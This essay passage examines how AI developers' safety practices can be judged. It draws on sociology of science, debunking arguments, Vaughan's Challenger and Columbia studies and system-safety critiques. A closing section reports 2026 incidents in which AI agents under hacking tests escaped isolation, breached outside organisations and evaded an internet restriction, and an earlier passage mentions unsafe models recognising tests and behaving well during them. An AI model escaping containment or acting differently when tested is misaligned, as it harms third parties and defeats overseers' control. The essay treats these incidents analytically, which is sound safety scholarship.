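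These choices already reflect social considerations, such as cost, safety rules and what a sponsor wants, even if nobody discusses them. Fisher and colleagues wanted an outsider in the laboratory to help researchers notice this, so that they could adjust their work deliberately. Without passing judgement, the outsider asks at each decision what problem the researcher is trying to solve, what matters in solving it, which alternatives exist and what might result from each.

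Fisher tried this at the University of Colorado, in an engineering laboratory that Mahajan directed. In *Ethnographic Invention* (2007), he reported that regular conversations with a researcher had changed how the researcher worked. Accounts of the project include modest practical changes, such as considering a different catalyst for making carbon nanotubes. Fisher later led a programme that placed doctoral students in about 20 laboratories in several countries.

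Daan Schuurbiers, one of the researchers who applied the method, distinguished two kinds of learning in *What Happens in the Lab* (2011). Scientists might find better ways to pursue their existing aims, or they might question those aims and the values behind them. Changes to a catalyst belong to the first kind, but he argued that midstream modulation could also encourage the second.

These studies are evidence that an observer can improve a practice without first settling on a moral theory. The laboratories were willing to admit an observer, and one of the method's inventors ran the Colorado laboratory, so the results may not apply to a company that distrusts outsiders. The studies also had no comparison groups, so they can't show how many of the changes would have happened anyway.

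At an AI developer, an observer could sit with the team that tests models and ask why it chose a particular test, what it would do with an ambiguous result and who would suffer if the result were wrong. An engineer might then add a test or refuse to describe a weak result as reassuring, but couldn't restore the pledge, because that decision belongs to the board. To influence the pledge, the observer would have to question the executives, who may be less willing to think aloud in front of a stranger.

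### Sociotechnical pragmatism

Watson, Mökander and Floridi (2024) applied pragmatism to AI in *Competing narratives in AI ethics*. They placed their "sociotechnical pragmatism" between "dogmatism", which relies on better technology to solve society's problems, and "skepticism", which stresses the harm AI does. They described these as simplified narratives that few people accept in full.

Watson and colleagues drew on the philosopher John Danaher to break the optimistic narrative into four premises: people can establish the relevant facts, they have values for evaluating them, the evaluation will be favourable on balance, and technology will be crucial to making it so. A mild sceptic might argue that AI's environmental harms outweigh its benefits. A radical sceptic denies that anyone can establish the facts or justify the values. Watson and colleagues placed the sociology of scientific knowledge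 in the radical group, but that classification doesn't fit researchers who adopted symmetry only as a rule of method.

Watson and colleagues hold that people can judge an AI system only in relation to a specific goal and the available alternatives. A welfare office considering an algorithm, for example, should compare the algorithm with its existing rules and staff, who also make biased decisions. The same applies to the pledge. The new policy is more usefully compared with what Anthropic could have done in February 2026, including the smaller commitments that GovAI suggested, than with a pause that every developer observes, a comparison that makes it look very bad. But a company could misuse this argument by choosing a poor alternative for the comparison.

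To judge a system by its consequences, a researcher has to know which consequences it caused. Watson and colleagues mistakenly wrote that SyRI, a Dutch fraud-detection system, had wrongly accused more than 26,000 families and led to the prime minister's offer to resign. Those events were part of a separate scandal over childcare benefits, in which the tax authority used a different risk model. A Dutch court had already stopped the use of SyRI in 2020 because it violated the right to privacy.

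They also asked decision-makers to be open about trade-offs, and used the idea of a Pareto frontier. An option is on the frontier if no alternative is better in one respect without being worse in another. Suppose a developer can choose among four release procedures, with these invented results:

| Procedure | Weeks of testing | Dangerous faults missed per 100 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Quick | 2 | 20 |
| Standard | 4 | 10 |
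| Committee | 6 | 12 |
| Full | 12 | 4 |

The committee procedure takes longer than the standard one and misses more faults, so nobody who cares only about speed and safety should choose it. The other three are on the frontier. A developer that chooses the standard procedure has in effect decided that catching ten more faults is worth two extra weeks, but that catching another six is not worth a further eight weeks. Measurement can rule out the committee procedure and show how long each of the others takes and how many faults it catches, but it can't determine how many weeks of delay are worth accepting to catch a dangerous fault.

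Watson and colleagues left that choice to democratic deliberation and to the communities that design AI systems or live with their effects. These groups may disagree, and Watson and colleagues gave no general rule for deciding whose view should count more. They also wrote that opposing AI "on principle" makes no sense to a pragmatist, yet they stated without further argument that society is obliged to put patients' safety first. Someone who objects to exposing people to a serious risk without their consent also starts from a principle, and can apply it to a particular AI system after learning the facts.

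The trio preferred to find out what works by "public and predetermined criteria". This adds an important safeguard to Dewey's account of revising values. A developer that changes a threshold after seeing a model's results may have learned that the threshold was badly designed, or it may be avoiding an inconvenient answer. Outsiders may not be able to tell which by comparing the old and new policies. It would be easier if the developer had announced beforehand what evidence would justify a change, and if someone else decided whether that evidence had appeared.

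## Whether a practice's social origins count against it

Critics often distrust a safety practice because of where it came from, but even a true account of its origins may leave open whether the practice is any good. Critics may say that a developer designed its release tests to suit its launch dates, or that researchers worry about human extinction because wealthy donors pay them to. Some evidence supports the commercial complaint, since staff at many companies have described deadlines that cut testing short.

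### The genetic fallacy

*Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy* (2021), a post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, gives the example of smoking bans. Nazi Germany was the first country to pass a public ban, and German scientists were among the first to find that smoking causes cancer. When Western countries considered similar bans much later, the tobacco industry was quick to point out this history, although it had no bearing on whether smoke harms bystanders.

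Philosophers call this mistake the genetic fallacy. The form most relevant here is concluding that a belief is false merely from how people came to hold it. *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking* (Srinivasan, 2019) credits Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel with coining the term in 1934. In a book four years later, the philosopher Hans Reichenbach separated the "context of discovery", which is how someone arrives at a theory, from the "context of justification", which is whether the theory has good support. He wrote the book in Istanbul after losing his post in Berlin in 1933, and he apparently wanted to answer the Nazis, who condemned theories of "Jewish origin", including his own.

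The same mistake can make a belief look better than it is. Klement's *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* (2002) describes a hypothetical politician who adopts a position on gun control because a study shows that she can't win otherwise. Her motive doesn't make the position wrong, just as her courage wouldn't have made it right if she had taken it despite losing donations. Likewise, a developer that publishes a capability threshold to impress investors may still have set it at a sensible level.

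### When origins do matter

Some origins do give people a reason to doubt a belief. In *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, Kahane (2011) described someone who decides what to believe by flipping a coin, a method unconnected with the truth. He also described a doting mother who admires whatever her son does and would admire the opposite just as much. Kahane called such processes "off track". Srinivasan calls the same charge "alethic indifference", from the Greek word for truth.

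Philosophers call an argument that uses an origin of this kind against a belief a debunking argument. Kahane gave it a general form, which a safety claim can fit:

1. **Causal premise:** The reviewers believe that the model is safe because their managers wanted to launch it.
2. **Epistemic premise:** The managers would have wanted to launch it whether or not it was safe.
3. Therefore, the reviewers' belief that the model is safe is unjustified.

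The causal premise requires that an off-track cause, meaning one unrelated to a belief's truth, prevented the evidence from affecting the belief. Having an off-track cause is not enough, because every belief has some. Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been a better musician, as Kahane noted, but this casts no doubt on relativity. Similarly, a company may set up a testing team purely because a disaster would ruin its sales. If the team then runs good tests and reports what it finds, its results still depend on the model's behaviour, even though the tests exist because of commercial pressure.

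A belief first held for a bad reason can also gain good support later. Suppose a developer chose a threshold because it was cheap to meet, and outside researchers then found that models below it gave amateurs no useful help with biological weapons. The developer now has a good reason to keep the threshold. Kahane distinguished this from rationalisation, in which the original motive also shapes the arguments that people find afterwards. A researcher therefore needs to know why a company kept a practice as well as why it started it.

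A successful debunking argument shows only that people lack a good reason for their belief, which may still be true. Klement's example was the magic eight-ball, a toy that answers yes-or-no questions at random and is right half the time. To show that a belief is probably false, a critic has to show that the process behind it is "anti-reliable", meaning it produces false beliefs much more often than true ones. Klement thought such processes were rare.

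### How much a deadline can matter

Commercial pressure may do no more than make reviewers slower to act on bad news, and it will seldom make a review as uninformative as a coin toss. A calculation with invented figures shows how much difference the slower response could make.

Suppose 10% of a developer's candidate models are unsafe. Reviewers pass 95% of the safe models and 20% of the unsafe ones. Of 1,000 candidates, 900 are safe, and 855 of these pass. The other 100 are unsafe, and 20 of these pass. The chance that a model is unsafe, given that it passed, is then

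P(unsafe | passed) = (0.10 × 0.20) / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.95) = 0.020 / 0.875 ≈ 2.3%

If a deadline leads the reviewers to pass 70% of the unsafe models instead of 20%, the chance that a model that passed is unsafe rises to 0.070 / 0.925, or about 7.6%. The table gives two other cases.

| Reviewers' situation | Safe models passed (of 900) | Unsafe models passed (of 100) | Chance that a passed model is unsafe |
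|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No deadline | 855 | 20 | 2.3% |
| Deadline | 855 | 70 | 7.6% |
| They pass 95% of everything | 855 | 95 | 10% |
| They fear a scandal | 540 | 5 | 0.9% |

If reviewers pass 95% of safe and unsafe models alike, outsiders learn nothing about a model's safety from a pass, and the risk that it is unsafe stays at 10%, as it was before the review. The debunking argument applies in full only to these reviewers, and even then nine out of ten of the models they pass are safe. A pass would be evidence of danger only if unsafe models passed more often than safe ones, for instance because they were better at recognising a test and behaving well during it.

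Even under the deadline, a pass reduces the risk from 10% to 7.6%, so a critic could fairly call the review weak, but not worthless. Whether 7.6% is tolerable is an evaluative question. It depends partly on whether people judge by expected harm or by consent, and partly on what "unsafe" means, since a model that sometimes insults its users is a much smaller problem than one that helps them make a biological weapon.

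Pressure can also make a pass more trustworthy. The reviewers who fear a scandal let through only five unsafe models, although they also hold back 360 safe ones.

### What a study has to show

To use this argument against a real review, a researcher has to show that the pressure existed, that it changed decisions, and in which direction. The direction matters because pressure that leads reviewers to block safe models is no reason to distrust a decision to pass a model.

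Frakes and Wasserman's *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* is a good example of how to do this. They studied the US patent office, where promoted examiners get less time for each application. They followed individual examiners through a series of promotions and found that the examiners then scrutinised applications less and granted more of them. Because they compared examiners with their earlier selves, they could rule out the possibility that lenient people held the more hurried jobs. The experience examiners gain as they rise is also an unlikely explanation, because it ought to make them better at spotting bad applications.

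According to a review on Jotwell, a website where law professors discuss new scholarship, the extra patents seemed to involve more mistakes, judging by later challenges in the United States and by parallel applications at foreign patent offices. Applicants rejected by hurried examiners were no more likely to appeal. Time pressure therefore seems to have led to wrongful grants without a matching rise in wrongful rejections. Frakes and Wasserman later estimated that more thorough examination would cost $660 million a year and save over $900 million in legal and application costs.

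Such findings can still provoke dispute. A 1992 law gave the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) deadlines for deciding on new drugs. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues found that the agency approved many drugs just before these deadlines, and that those drugs later had more safety problems, the Harvard Gazette (2008) reported. According to CTV News' *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety*, the FDA responded with its own figures, which also showed somewhat more withdrawals among drugs approved just before the deadline, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. The agency's head of drugs added that it could always refuse a drug if it had any safety question. That answer shows that the FDA could resist its deadlines, but not that it did. Carpenter's team rechecked its statistics and stood by them.

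A single AI developer releases too few models for a statistical study like these, so an experiment would be more practical. The developer could plant known faults in some test models, give some review teams two weeks and others six, and count how many faulty models each team passed. This would provide measured values for the percentages invented for the calculation above.

Without such an experiment, researchers have to rely on documents, interviews and observation, which reveal pressure better than they reveal its effects. Emails and launch calendars can establish that managers set a deadline and when the reviewers heard about it. Interviews can establish that the reviewers felt hurried, but they are a poor guide to whether the hurry changed a decision because, as Klement remarked, the causes of most of our beliefs are opaque even to us. A reviewer may sincerely but wrongly deny that the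 deadline affected her, or blame it for a decision she would have made anyway.

Documents are stronger evidence if they show that a verdict changed after a manager intervened, with no new test results in between. An observer might watch a team reclassify a failed test as a minor issue an hour before a launch meeting. That is strong evidence about one decision, although the team might have done the same with another month to think. Comparing hurried releases with unhurried ones would help show whether time pressure affected the decisions.

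To find the direction of the errors, someone also has to check independently which models were safe, including those the reviewers blocked. Researchers who study only disasters tend to find pressure behind them, but NASA had also flown shuttles safely under schedule pressure before it lost Challenger in 1986.

### Social causes on every side

A defender of the practice can reply that social pressures shape everything people do, including good safety practices and the critic's own objections. An airline may inspect its planes carefully because it fears lawsuits. A professor who condemns a developer's tests may want to publish, please a funder or fit in with colleagues, and under the symmetry rule sociologists should look for such causes on both sides. Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, examined how often people can rationally keep a belief by dismissing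 those who disagree as biased. As his title implies, anyone who does this has to consider their own biases too.

This reply succeeds against anyone who thinks a practice is unreliable merely because it has social causes. But the narrower argument concerns only causes that make people insensitive to the facts. Outside testers who build their reputations by finding faults have a selfish reason to look hard. They may exaggerate trivial faults, but they still have more to report about a dangerous model than a safe one. Managers with a launch date to meet, by contrast, gain from a pass whether the model is dangerous or safe.

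Srinivasan pointed out that debunkers can also undermine themselves. Many of them rely on the principle that people don't know something if their way of forming beliefs could easily have misled them. She observed that philosophers are much more likely to accept this principle if they trained at Oxford in recent years. Anyone who rejects beliefs because they depend on upbringing should therefore reject the principle too.

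Arguments from origins are weakest against values. Srinivasan imagined a critic who attributes her feminism to leftist indoctrination. She would answer that it comes from reflecting on her own and other women's experiences. They disagree about which process produced the belief, and Srinivasan thinks they can't settle this without relying on their existing views of feminism. A similar deadlock would arise if a critic attributed a safety researcher's concern about extinction to the field's forums and funders, and the researcher attributed it to good arguments.

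Whatever the origins of a safety review, people can test it by planting a fault and seeing whether the reviewers find it. The claim that a review catches dangerous models is therefore much more vulnerable to an argument from origins than the claim that preventing extinction matters most.

People who keep a belief they would not have held with a different upbringing must suppose that they were lucky in their background. Sometimes this is reasonable. William Paley, who believed that nature showed intelligent design, died four years before Darwin was born. Srinivasan thought we could be confident that Paley would have changed his mind if he had seen Darwin's evidence. It is harder to be confident that an AI ethicist and an AI safety researcher would agree on which harms matter most if each read everything the other had read.

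### Bad motives and good results

The Nazi smoking ban also illustrates a second reply, that a practice adopted from bad motives may still work. A company that tests its models only to avoid lawsuits can find real faults and fix them. Anyone who cares mainly about the people at risk should prefer that company to a well-meaning one whose tests miss such faults.

Knowing why a company adopted a safety practice can still help researchers find the practice's weaknesses. A company that fears lawsuits will probably test for harms that people can sue over, such as defamation, and may neglect harms that nobody could trace back to it. Researchers can check first for the harms it may have neglected.

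Some histories of ideas are meant to show what an idea does, whether or not it is true. Srinivasan read Nietzsche and Foucault this way, and gave the historian Samuel Moyn's work on human rights as a recent example. On her reading, Moyn argued that talk of human rights helps powerful states keep their dominance while claiming to serve justice, which partly explains why such talk has been so successful. The philosopher John Tasioulas objected that this confuses human rights with people's imperfect attempts to fulfil them. Srinivasan answered that Moyn was describing a function of how people talk about human rights, not holding the rights themselves responsible for anything.

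A researcher could find that companies keep a safety framework mainly because it reassures governments and delays stricter laws. This finding wouldn't discredit the framework's tests, because it could be true even if every test were accurate. Combined with the bridge premise that companies shouldn't use voluntary rules to avoid binding ones, it would support criticism of the companies' reasons for keeping the framework.

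A practice's origins also matter when they give it authority. Charles Barzun, a law professor at the University of Virginia, argues that the history of a principle or practice is properly relevant to several kinds of legal reasoning, including reasoning by authority. A speed limit binds drivers because a body with the right to set it did so. The same limit posted by a resident would not bind them, even if it were sensible. So someone who thinks a safety threshold needs public approval commits no fallacy by objecting that only the company's board approved it.

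### Doubting a claim and blaming its makers

A field can become biased while everyone in it stays honest, so evidence of bias need not be an accusation of dishonesty, though people sometimes treat it as one. Holman and Bruner (2017) argued in *Experimentation by industrial selection* that this can happen, using the history of medicine and a formal model of how industry funds research. Scientists studying the same drug use different methods, some of which happen to favour the drug. If a company funds the scientists who already use those methods, those scientists can do and publish more research. A system that rewards merit then gives them more influence, although none of them has lied or changed their mind for money.

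Safety testing could go wrong in the same way. Suppose a developer tries three honest testing firms and keeps hiring the one whose methods find the fewest faults. That firm's staff may believe in their methods and report their results accurately. Outsiders would still have good reason to discount a pass from the firm, but little reason to blame its staff. The developer's managers deserve blame if they wanted a lenient firm, but less if they chose it for its speed and didn't know how much it missed.

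People can also deserve blame for a claim that turns out to be true. If a manager announces that a model has passed its tests before she has read the results, she has misled the public even if the model did pass. A journalist who exposes her has shown that her word is unreliable, but hasn't found anything wrong with the model.

Blame depends on what people knew and what they could have done. Kahane noted that, on some views, people can be justified in holding a belief produced by a process that doesn't track the truth, as long as they don't know this. Once they find out, they can't reasonably go on as before. An engineer who learns that her hurried colleagues pass 70% of unsafe models, but continues to tell customers that only 2.3% of the models that pass are unsafe, is deceiving them. If she reports the problem and an executive keeps both the deadline and the old figure, much of the blame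 shifts to the executive.

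## When descriptions have been used to judge safety practices

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, and its crew of seven died. Rubber O-rings that should have sealed a joint in one of the solid rocket boosters had let hot gas escape. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had objected to launching in the cold forecast for the morning. Managers at Thiokol and NASA went ahead anyway. A presidential commission found that O-rings had suffered damage on shuttle flights for years, and most people concluded that NASA's managers had broken their own rules and gambled with the crew's lives to stay on schedule.

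The sociologist Diane Vaughan began with the same suspicion. She was comparing cases of misconduct by organisations and thought NASA would make a good example. By the time she published *The Challenger Launch Decision* in 1996, she had changed her mind. She explained how in *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004).

### How NASA came to accept O-ring damage

Vaughan reconstructed the engineers' decisions mainly from documents. The investigation had left an unusually full record at the US National Archives, including more than 122,000 pages of NASA papers and transcripts of 160 interviews by government investigators. She also obtained the engineers' risk assessments for every launch, watched recordings of the hearings and interviewed many of the people involved.

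More than a year into the project, she examined the three most controversial "rule violations" and found that NASA's rules had permitted all of them. Outsiders had also misunderstood some of NASA's language. In 1985, after extensive O-ring damage on one flight, NASA placed a "launch constraint" on the boosters, which meant that they needed an extra review. The manager in charge of the boosters waived the constraint before each later flight that year without fixing the O-rings. At NASA, a waiver was a signed record that the review had taken place and allowed an exception, but members of the commission thought he had ignored a rule.

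The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the commission, found the words "acceptable risk" in the booster documents and compared NASA's reasoning to Russian roulette. Vaughan found the same words in the documents for other parts of the shuttle. NASA regarded the shuttle as experimental and required engineers to state before each launch whether the remaining risks were acceptable.

She then traced how the engineers reached that judgement. When they found O-ring damage after a flight, they first treated it as a sign of danger, then analysed it, concluded that the joint could tolerate it and recorded it as an acceptable risk. If the next flight returned safely, the decision became a precedent for accepting similar damage. Over the years they accepted more and more damage. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, in which a group comes to treat departures from its own safety expectations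 as normal. The engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had themselves judged the earlier damage acceptable.

Vaughan explained the pattern partly by how each decision made the next one easier. Budget cuts had also made compromises between cost, schedule and safety look normal to managers and engineers. One manager told her he spent far more time on faulty parachutes, because a booster that sank was expensive, whereas "we were just eroding O-rings". Finally, NASA's structure hid how serious the problem was. Thick packets of charts and day-long arguments at the lowest level of review shrank to two pages and ten minutes at the top.

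### Mistake or misconduct?

Vaughan concluded that the accident resulted from "mistake, not misconduct". Her description supports this verdict only when combined with her own definition of misconduct, which required someone to break a rule. The managers and engineers had largely followed NASA's rules, so they weren't guilty of misconduct in this sense.

People can follow every rule and still be negligent. In the discussion before the launch, managers looked at the temperatures of the flights with O-ring damage but didn't compare them with the undamaged flights. The commission later did so. All four flights with O-ring temperatures of 63°F (17°C) or below had shown damage, compared with three of the 20 flights at 66°F (19°C) or above. There are 10,626 ways to pick four flights out of 24, and only 35 of them pick four of the seven damaged ones. If temperature had made no difference, the probability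 that the four coldest flights would all have damage was therefore

35 / 10,626 ≈ 0.003

or about one in 300. It is easier to think of the right comparison after an accident, but temperature was the very subject of that evening's discussion. By the standards of their own profession, the people involved did poor work, and Vaughan herself called the history of their decisions an "incremental descent into poor judgment".

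They aren't equally to blame, since an engineer with no authority to stop the launch has a better excuse than a manager who could have waited for a warmer day.

The same facts count more heavily against NASA as an organisation. If managers had broken good rules, NASA could have replaced them and kept the rules. Because they followed the rules, their replacements would probably have done the same. The people who set the rules, the launch rate and the budget are more to blame, and Vaughan traced the pressure to decisions in the White House and Congress. If people are responsible in proportion to what they knew and controlled, her study therefore gives grounds for partly excusing the engineers and condemning the organisation.

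William Lynch and Ronald Kline asked what engineers should learn from Diane Vaughan's study of the Challenger disaster in *Engineering Practice and Engineering Ethics* (2000). Ethics courses often taught the disaster as the story of a brave engineer, Thiokol's Roger Boisjoly, and the managers who overruled him. Lynch and Kline thought such stories focused on the final crisis and neglected the routine decisions that had led to it. They wanted students to learn how precedents, small changes and fallible judgement can build up risk, so that they could act before a crisis required heroism.

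Their standard was the duty to protect public health, safety and welfare, which American engineering societies had already written into their codes of ethics, so they didn't have to persuade engineers to accept a new value. They used Vaughan's description to show that the duty begins earlier than many engineers suppose, and they criticized the teaching of ethics, not anyone at NASA. But better training can't give people authority, and one engineer told investigators that the right thing would have been to do everything possible to stop the launch, but that this was beyond someone of that grade.

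### The Columbia inquiry

On 1 February 2003, NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, and another crew of seven. During launch, a piece of insulating foam had broken off the external fuel tank and damaged the left wing, which let hot gas into the wing during re-entry. Engineers had asked for satellite images of the damage while Columbia was in orbit, but managers had turned them down. Foam had struck the shuttle on every earlier mission. "We were comfortable with it," the shuttle programme manager said the day after the accident.

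In the last paragraph of her book, Vaughan had predicted another accident, because the pressures on NASA had not gone away. Harold Gehman, the retired admiral who led the official inquiry, read the book within two weeks of the accident and recommended it to his colleagues. Vaughan testified in April and then joined the inquiry's staff. According to her curriculum vitae, she wrote chapter 8 of its report.

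The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) concluded that NASA had tolerated foam problems "without sufficient engineering justification". The board could judge NASA by NASA's own standards. The agency's specifications had ruled out almost any debris from the critical part of the tank during ascent, and the safety staff it employed to provide checks and balances had stayed silent. At Vaughan's hearing, board member Sheila Widnall observed that engineers who had once needed to prove that it was safe to fly now apparently had to prove that it wasn't.

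The board also studied other technical faults from the same period that had led NASA to stop launches until it fixed them. This comparison strengthened the board's case by showing that people working under the same conditions could enforce the standard when they took a fault seriously. The board judged that NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam. It recommended an independent technical authority to control the shuttle's requirements and decide on every waiver.

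Vaughan (2006), in *NASA Revisited*, looked back on how the board had used her work. She thought her theory had reached a government inquiry mainly by analogy, because the investigators recognised its patterns in their own evidence. But she did not fully control how others interpreted it. The Air Force safety specialists drafting the chapter on organisational causes believed strongly in individual leadership, and she debated with them whether psychology or the structure of NASA better explained the evidence. Reporters passed over her chart of how political decisions affected engineers in favour of her joke that even her high-school boyfriend had called about the book, but NASA never had. A NASA official then telephoned her and spent two hours denying any similarity between the accidents.

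The board's report is weaker confirmation of Vaughan's theory than it may seem, because the investigators read her book while they were still gathering evidence and she helped write the conclusions. But the evidence of the foam strikes and the refused requests for images doesn't depend on her theory, and she also told the board about differences between the accidents. For example, she testified that she had so far seen no evidence that schedule pressure had directly affected the decisions about Columbia, as it had for Challenger.

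### Lessons from disasters for AI developers

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, argued that AI developers are repeating organisational mistakes that contributed to earlier disasters. The title adapts that of Ralph Nader's 1965 attack on the car industry, and AUC, or "area under the curve", is a common score for a model's performance. They drew on system safety, an engineering discipline whose practitioners look for dangers in the way people, machines and organisations interact. They described six recurring problems, including these parallels:

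| Problem | Earlier case | Parallel in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Underestimating risk | Challenger | Treating test scores as proof of safety |
| Incentives that favour growth | Boeing 737 MAX | Safety reviewers who can't block a release |
| Permanent rush | Chernobyl | Talk of an "AI race" and rapid product cycles |
| Hiding bad news | Silicon Valley Bank | Sidelining research on harms |
| Assuming that safe parts make a safe system | Chernobyl | Relying on filters and guard models |
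| Passing on responsibility | Uber's fatal self-driving crash in 2018 | Expecting a "human in the loop" to catch errors |

At Silicon Valley Bank, for example, the risk department ran a test that showed how badly rising interest rates would hurt the bank. It responded by changing the assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank collapsed.

These histories are better documented than the parallels, though some details are open to dispute. Kroll and colleagues wrote that investigators of Chernobyl found no departure from procedure by the operators. When international experts revised their account of the accident in 1992, they moved much of the blame to the reactor's design but still faulted some of the operators' actions. For AI, the interview studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed support the claims about deadlines and incentives, but the evidence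 comes mostly from companies that don't build the most capable models.

Kroll and colleagues warned developers not to treat a "safety culture" as the remedy. Following the sociologist Susan Silbey, they criticised engineers who think of culture as something they can install, like an operating system. A culture may make it acceptable for a junior pilot to overrule a senior one, but the decision will stand only if the organisation will accept the short-term loss. They also doubted the value of appointing an official critic, because in experiments a devil's advocate had little effect when colleagues knew that the disagreement was only a role.

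Kroll and colleagues thought it mattered more whether an organisation had agreed in advance to treat a concern as decisive. Their example was the "error budget", which engineers at Google and elsewhere use to keep online services running. If a company wants a service to be available 99.9% of the time, the service may be down for 43.2 minutes over 30 days. If it exceeds this allowance, the team delays new features. Senior managers can often override the rule, but they deliberately make this difficult and have to review the decision afterwards. The rule works because the company also wants a reputation for reliability. They accepted that where safety conflicts with a company's interests, outsiders such as regulators have to impose the commitment.

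Their criticism of AI developers relies partly on the standards of system safety and partly on a view about whose safety matters most. They wrote that AI safety "ought to focus on" current harms that fall hardest on marginalised communities, and they rejected questions about hypothetical future AI. The histories of Challenger and Chernobyl don't support that priority. A researcher worried about human extinction could use the same six lessons to criticise a hurried test for biological weapons.

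Their version of Challenger also differs from Vaughan's. They described a few engineers who warned repeatedly about the cold, while pressure at NASA and Thiokol kept their warnings from being decisive. Vaughan found that before the final evening, Boisjoly and Leon Ray, a NASA colleague who had also worked on the O-rings, had both agreed that the boosters were an acceptable risk. The difference is important for AI developers because protecting dissenters does nothing when everyone sincerely agrees on a bad judgement.

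### Can a general-purpose model be safe?

In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) applied system safety to the International AI Safety Report, in which 96 experts had found that no existing technique could reliably prevent even openly unsafe outputs from general-purpose AI. Dobbe accepted this finding but argued that the experts had confused safety with reliability.

Dobbe took the distinction between reliability and safety from the engineer Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety. A face-recognition system that works perfectly can help a malicious user persecute a minority. Aviation weather forecasts are sometimes wrong, but flying can remain safe because pilots receive new measurements and are trained for sudden weather changes. Reliability is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for safety. Dobbe held that people can judge safety only for a whole system in a particular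 setting, so no model is safe by itself. He concluded that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron and that people in safety-critical work may do better with simpler systems.

His standard has some authority because it comes from a discipline with decades of experience of software in dangerous machines. But his argument doesn't fully support his conclusion. If calling a model safe makes no sense without considering how people use it, neither does calling it unsafe. The argument does show that nobody has established that a general-purpose model is safe for every use. To conclude that a hospital shouldn't use one, we also need the premise that developers must prove safety before critics have to prove danger. Widnall thought NASA had abandoned that rule. Most people would accept that rule for a crewed spacecraft, but fewer would for a chatbot that suggests recipes.

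Dobbe's answer to whether general-purpose systems are fundamentally unsafe was "In some ways, yes". He also argued that developers who can foresee a malfunction should prevent the harm themselves and not expect ordinary users to notice the fault. This argument is more persuasive than the point about the oxymoron because it relies on the widely shared view that people who know of a danger and can do something about it are responsible for it.

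### From a description to a code

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* turns a description into rules. Its author, Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University, drew partly on Ahmed and colleagues' account of a close community that relies heavily on trust and reputation. To address this reliance, Navaie proposed duties to publish data and code and to have an independent team try to disprove any major safety claim. Navaie also made the community's habit of sharing ideas on forums into a formal duty to share research materials. A committee would have to approve and document any exception for dangerous information.

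The code has eight principles, and reviewers score a paper 0, 1 or 2 on each. Researchers must also report failures and conflicts of interest, match their claims to their evidence, preserve their materials, invite attacks on their results and keep a register of what they don't know. Navaie described the eighth principle inconsistently. In the list of duties it is "epistemic hygiene", which includes appointing devil's advocates, but in the scoring guide it is "decision relevance", which means explaining what a decision-maker may and may not conclude.

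Ahmed and colleagues' findings don't entail any of these duties. Someone who mainly wanted quick progress might welcome trust because it saves time. Navaie added the sociologist Robert Merton's ideals of science, under which researchers share their findings, judge claims by method rather than status, and scrutinise claims systematically. Navaie also valued outsiders' ability to contest claims. The code is also based on precaution, since it requires stronger evidence for a safety claim when a failure would be more severe or harder to reverse. Navaie cited the aviation industry's target of no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, but only as an analogy, since nobody has the data to calculate such a figure for advanced AI.

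Navaie tried the scoring guide on eight influential papers. All eight scored zero for full reporting and for their treatment of uncertainty. Navaie also wrote that independent verification scored near zero in every group of papers. But in Navaie's table, it scored 1 for the papers on interpretability and robustness and averaged 0.75 for those on learning from human preferences. In a separate pilot, Navaie found that none of ten papers cited an independent check of its main claim. Because the sample was so small, the true share of papers that cite one could be as high as 28%.

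Navaie published the code in 2026. One of the eight papers dates from 2017, and none of the papers' authors had agreed to the code. A low score means that a paper lacks something the code asks for, which is a failing only if the researchers should have provided it at the time. Navaie also acknowledged that nobody knows whether papers with higher scores lead to safer systems.

To stop researchers from satisfying the code with empty paperwork, Navaie proposed random inspections and a lottery to choose which important claims outsiders would check. A laboratory that adopted the code alone might still fall behind its rivals, as Anthropic feared it would if it paused alone. Navaie therefore wanted journals, funders and regulators to require the code, and suggested that funders spend 5–10% of their safety budgets on trying to refute prominent claims.

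### The security incidents of 2026

Developers had to judge their own safety practices after several incidents in 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely source. In August, OpenAI published a technical report on the incident and METR published an independent investigation. The agents were supposed to be isolated, so a basic check had failed, and OpenAI did not trace the attack to its own test in time to stop it.

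At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during tests that its staff had set up incorrectly, going back to April. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external tests of hacking ability and paused some riskier training for several weeks. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks. After another agent evaded an internet restriction in September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had stopped training its latest models until it was confident it had additional safeguards. OpenAI thus judged its earlier controls inadequate. A US senator had already opened an investigation into the Hugging Face breach.

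Both companies had intended the tests to stay inside their own systems, so the incidents were failures by the companies' own standards. People who think the dangers of AI are exaggerated can accept this as readily as people who expect a catastrophe. They may still disagree about whether a two-week pause was long enough, or whether companies should run such tests at all.

Calling the incidents normalization of deviance would be premature without evidence that staff had noticed earlier failures of isolation, analysed them and come to accept them. The same caution applies to Anthropic's changes to its research threshold. Correcting a vague definition is ordinary maintenance. Vaughan's term would fit if staff had seen signs that a model was crossing the old threshold and then decided they were acceptable.

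### Agreed and disputed standards

The Columbia board could reach a verdict fairly easily because everyone involved wanted shuttle crews to return safely, and NASA had written down much of what that required. AI developers have fewer agreed standards, though one is that dangerous tests should be contained.

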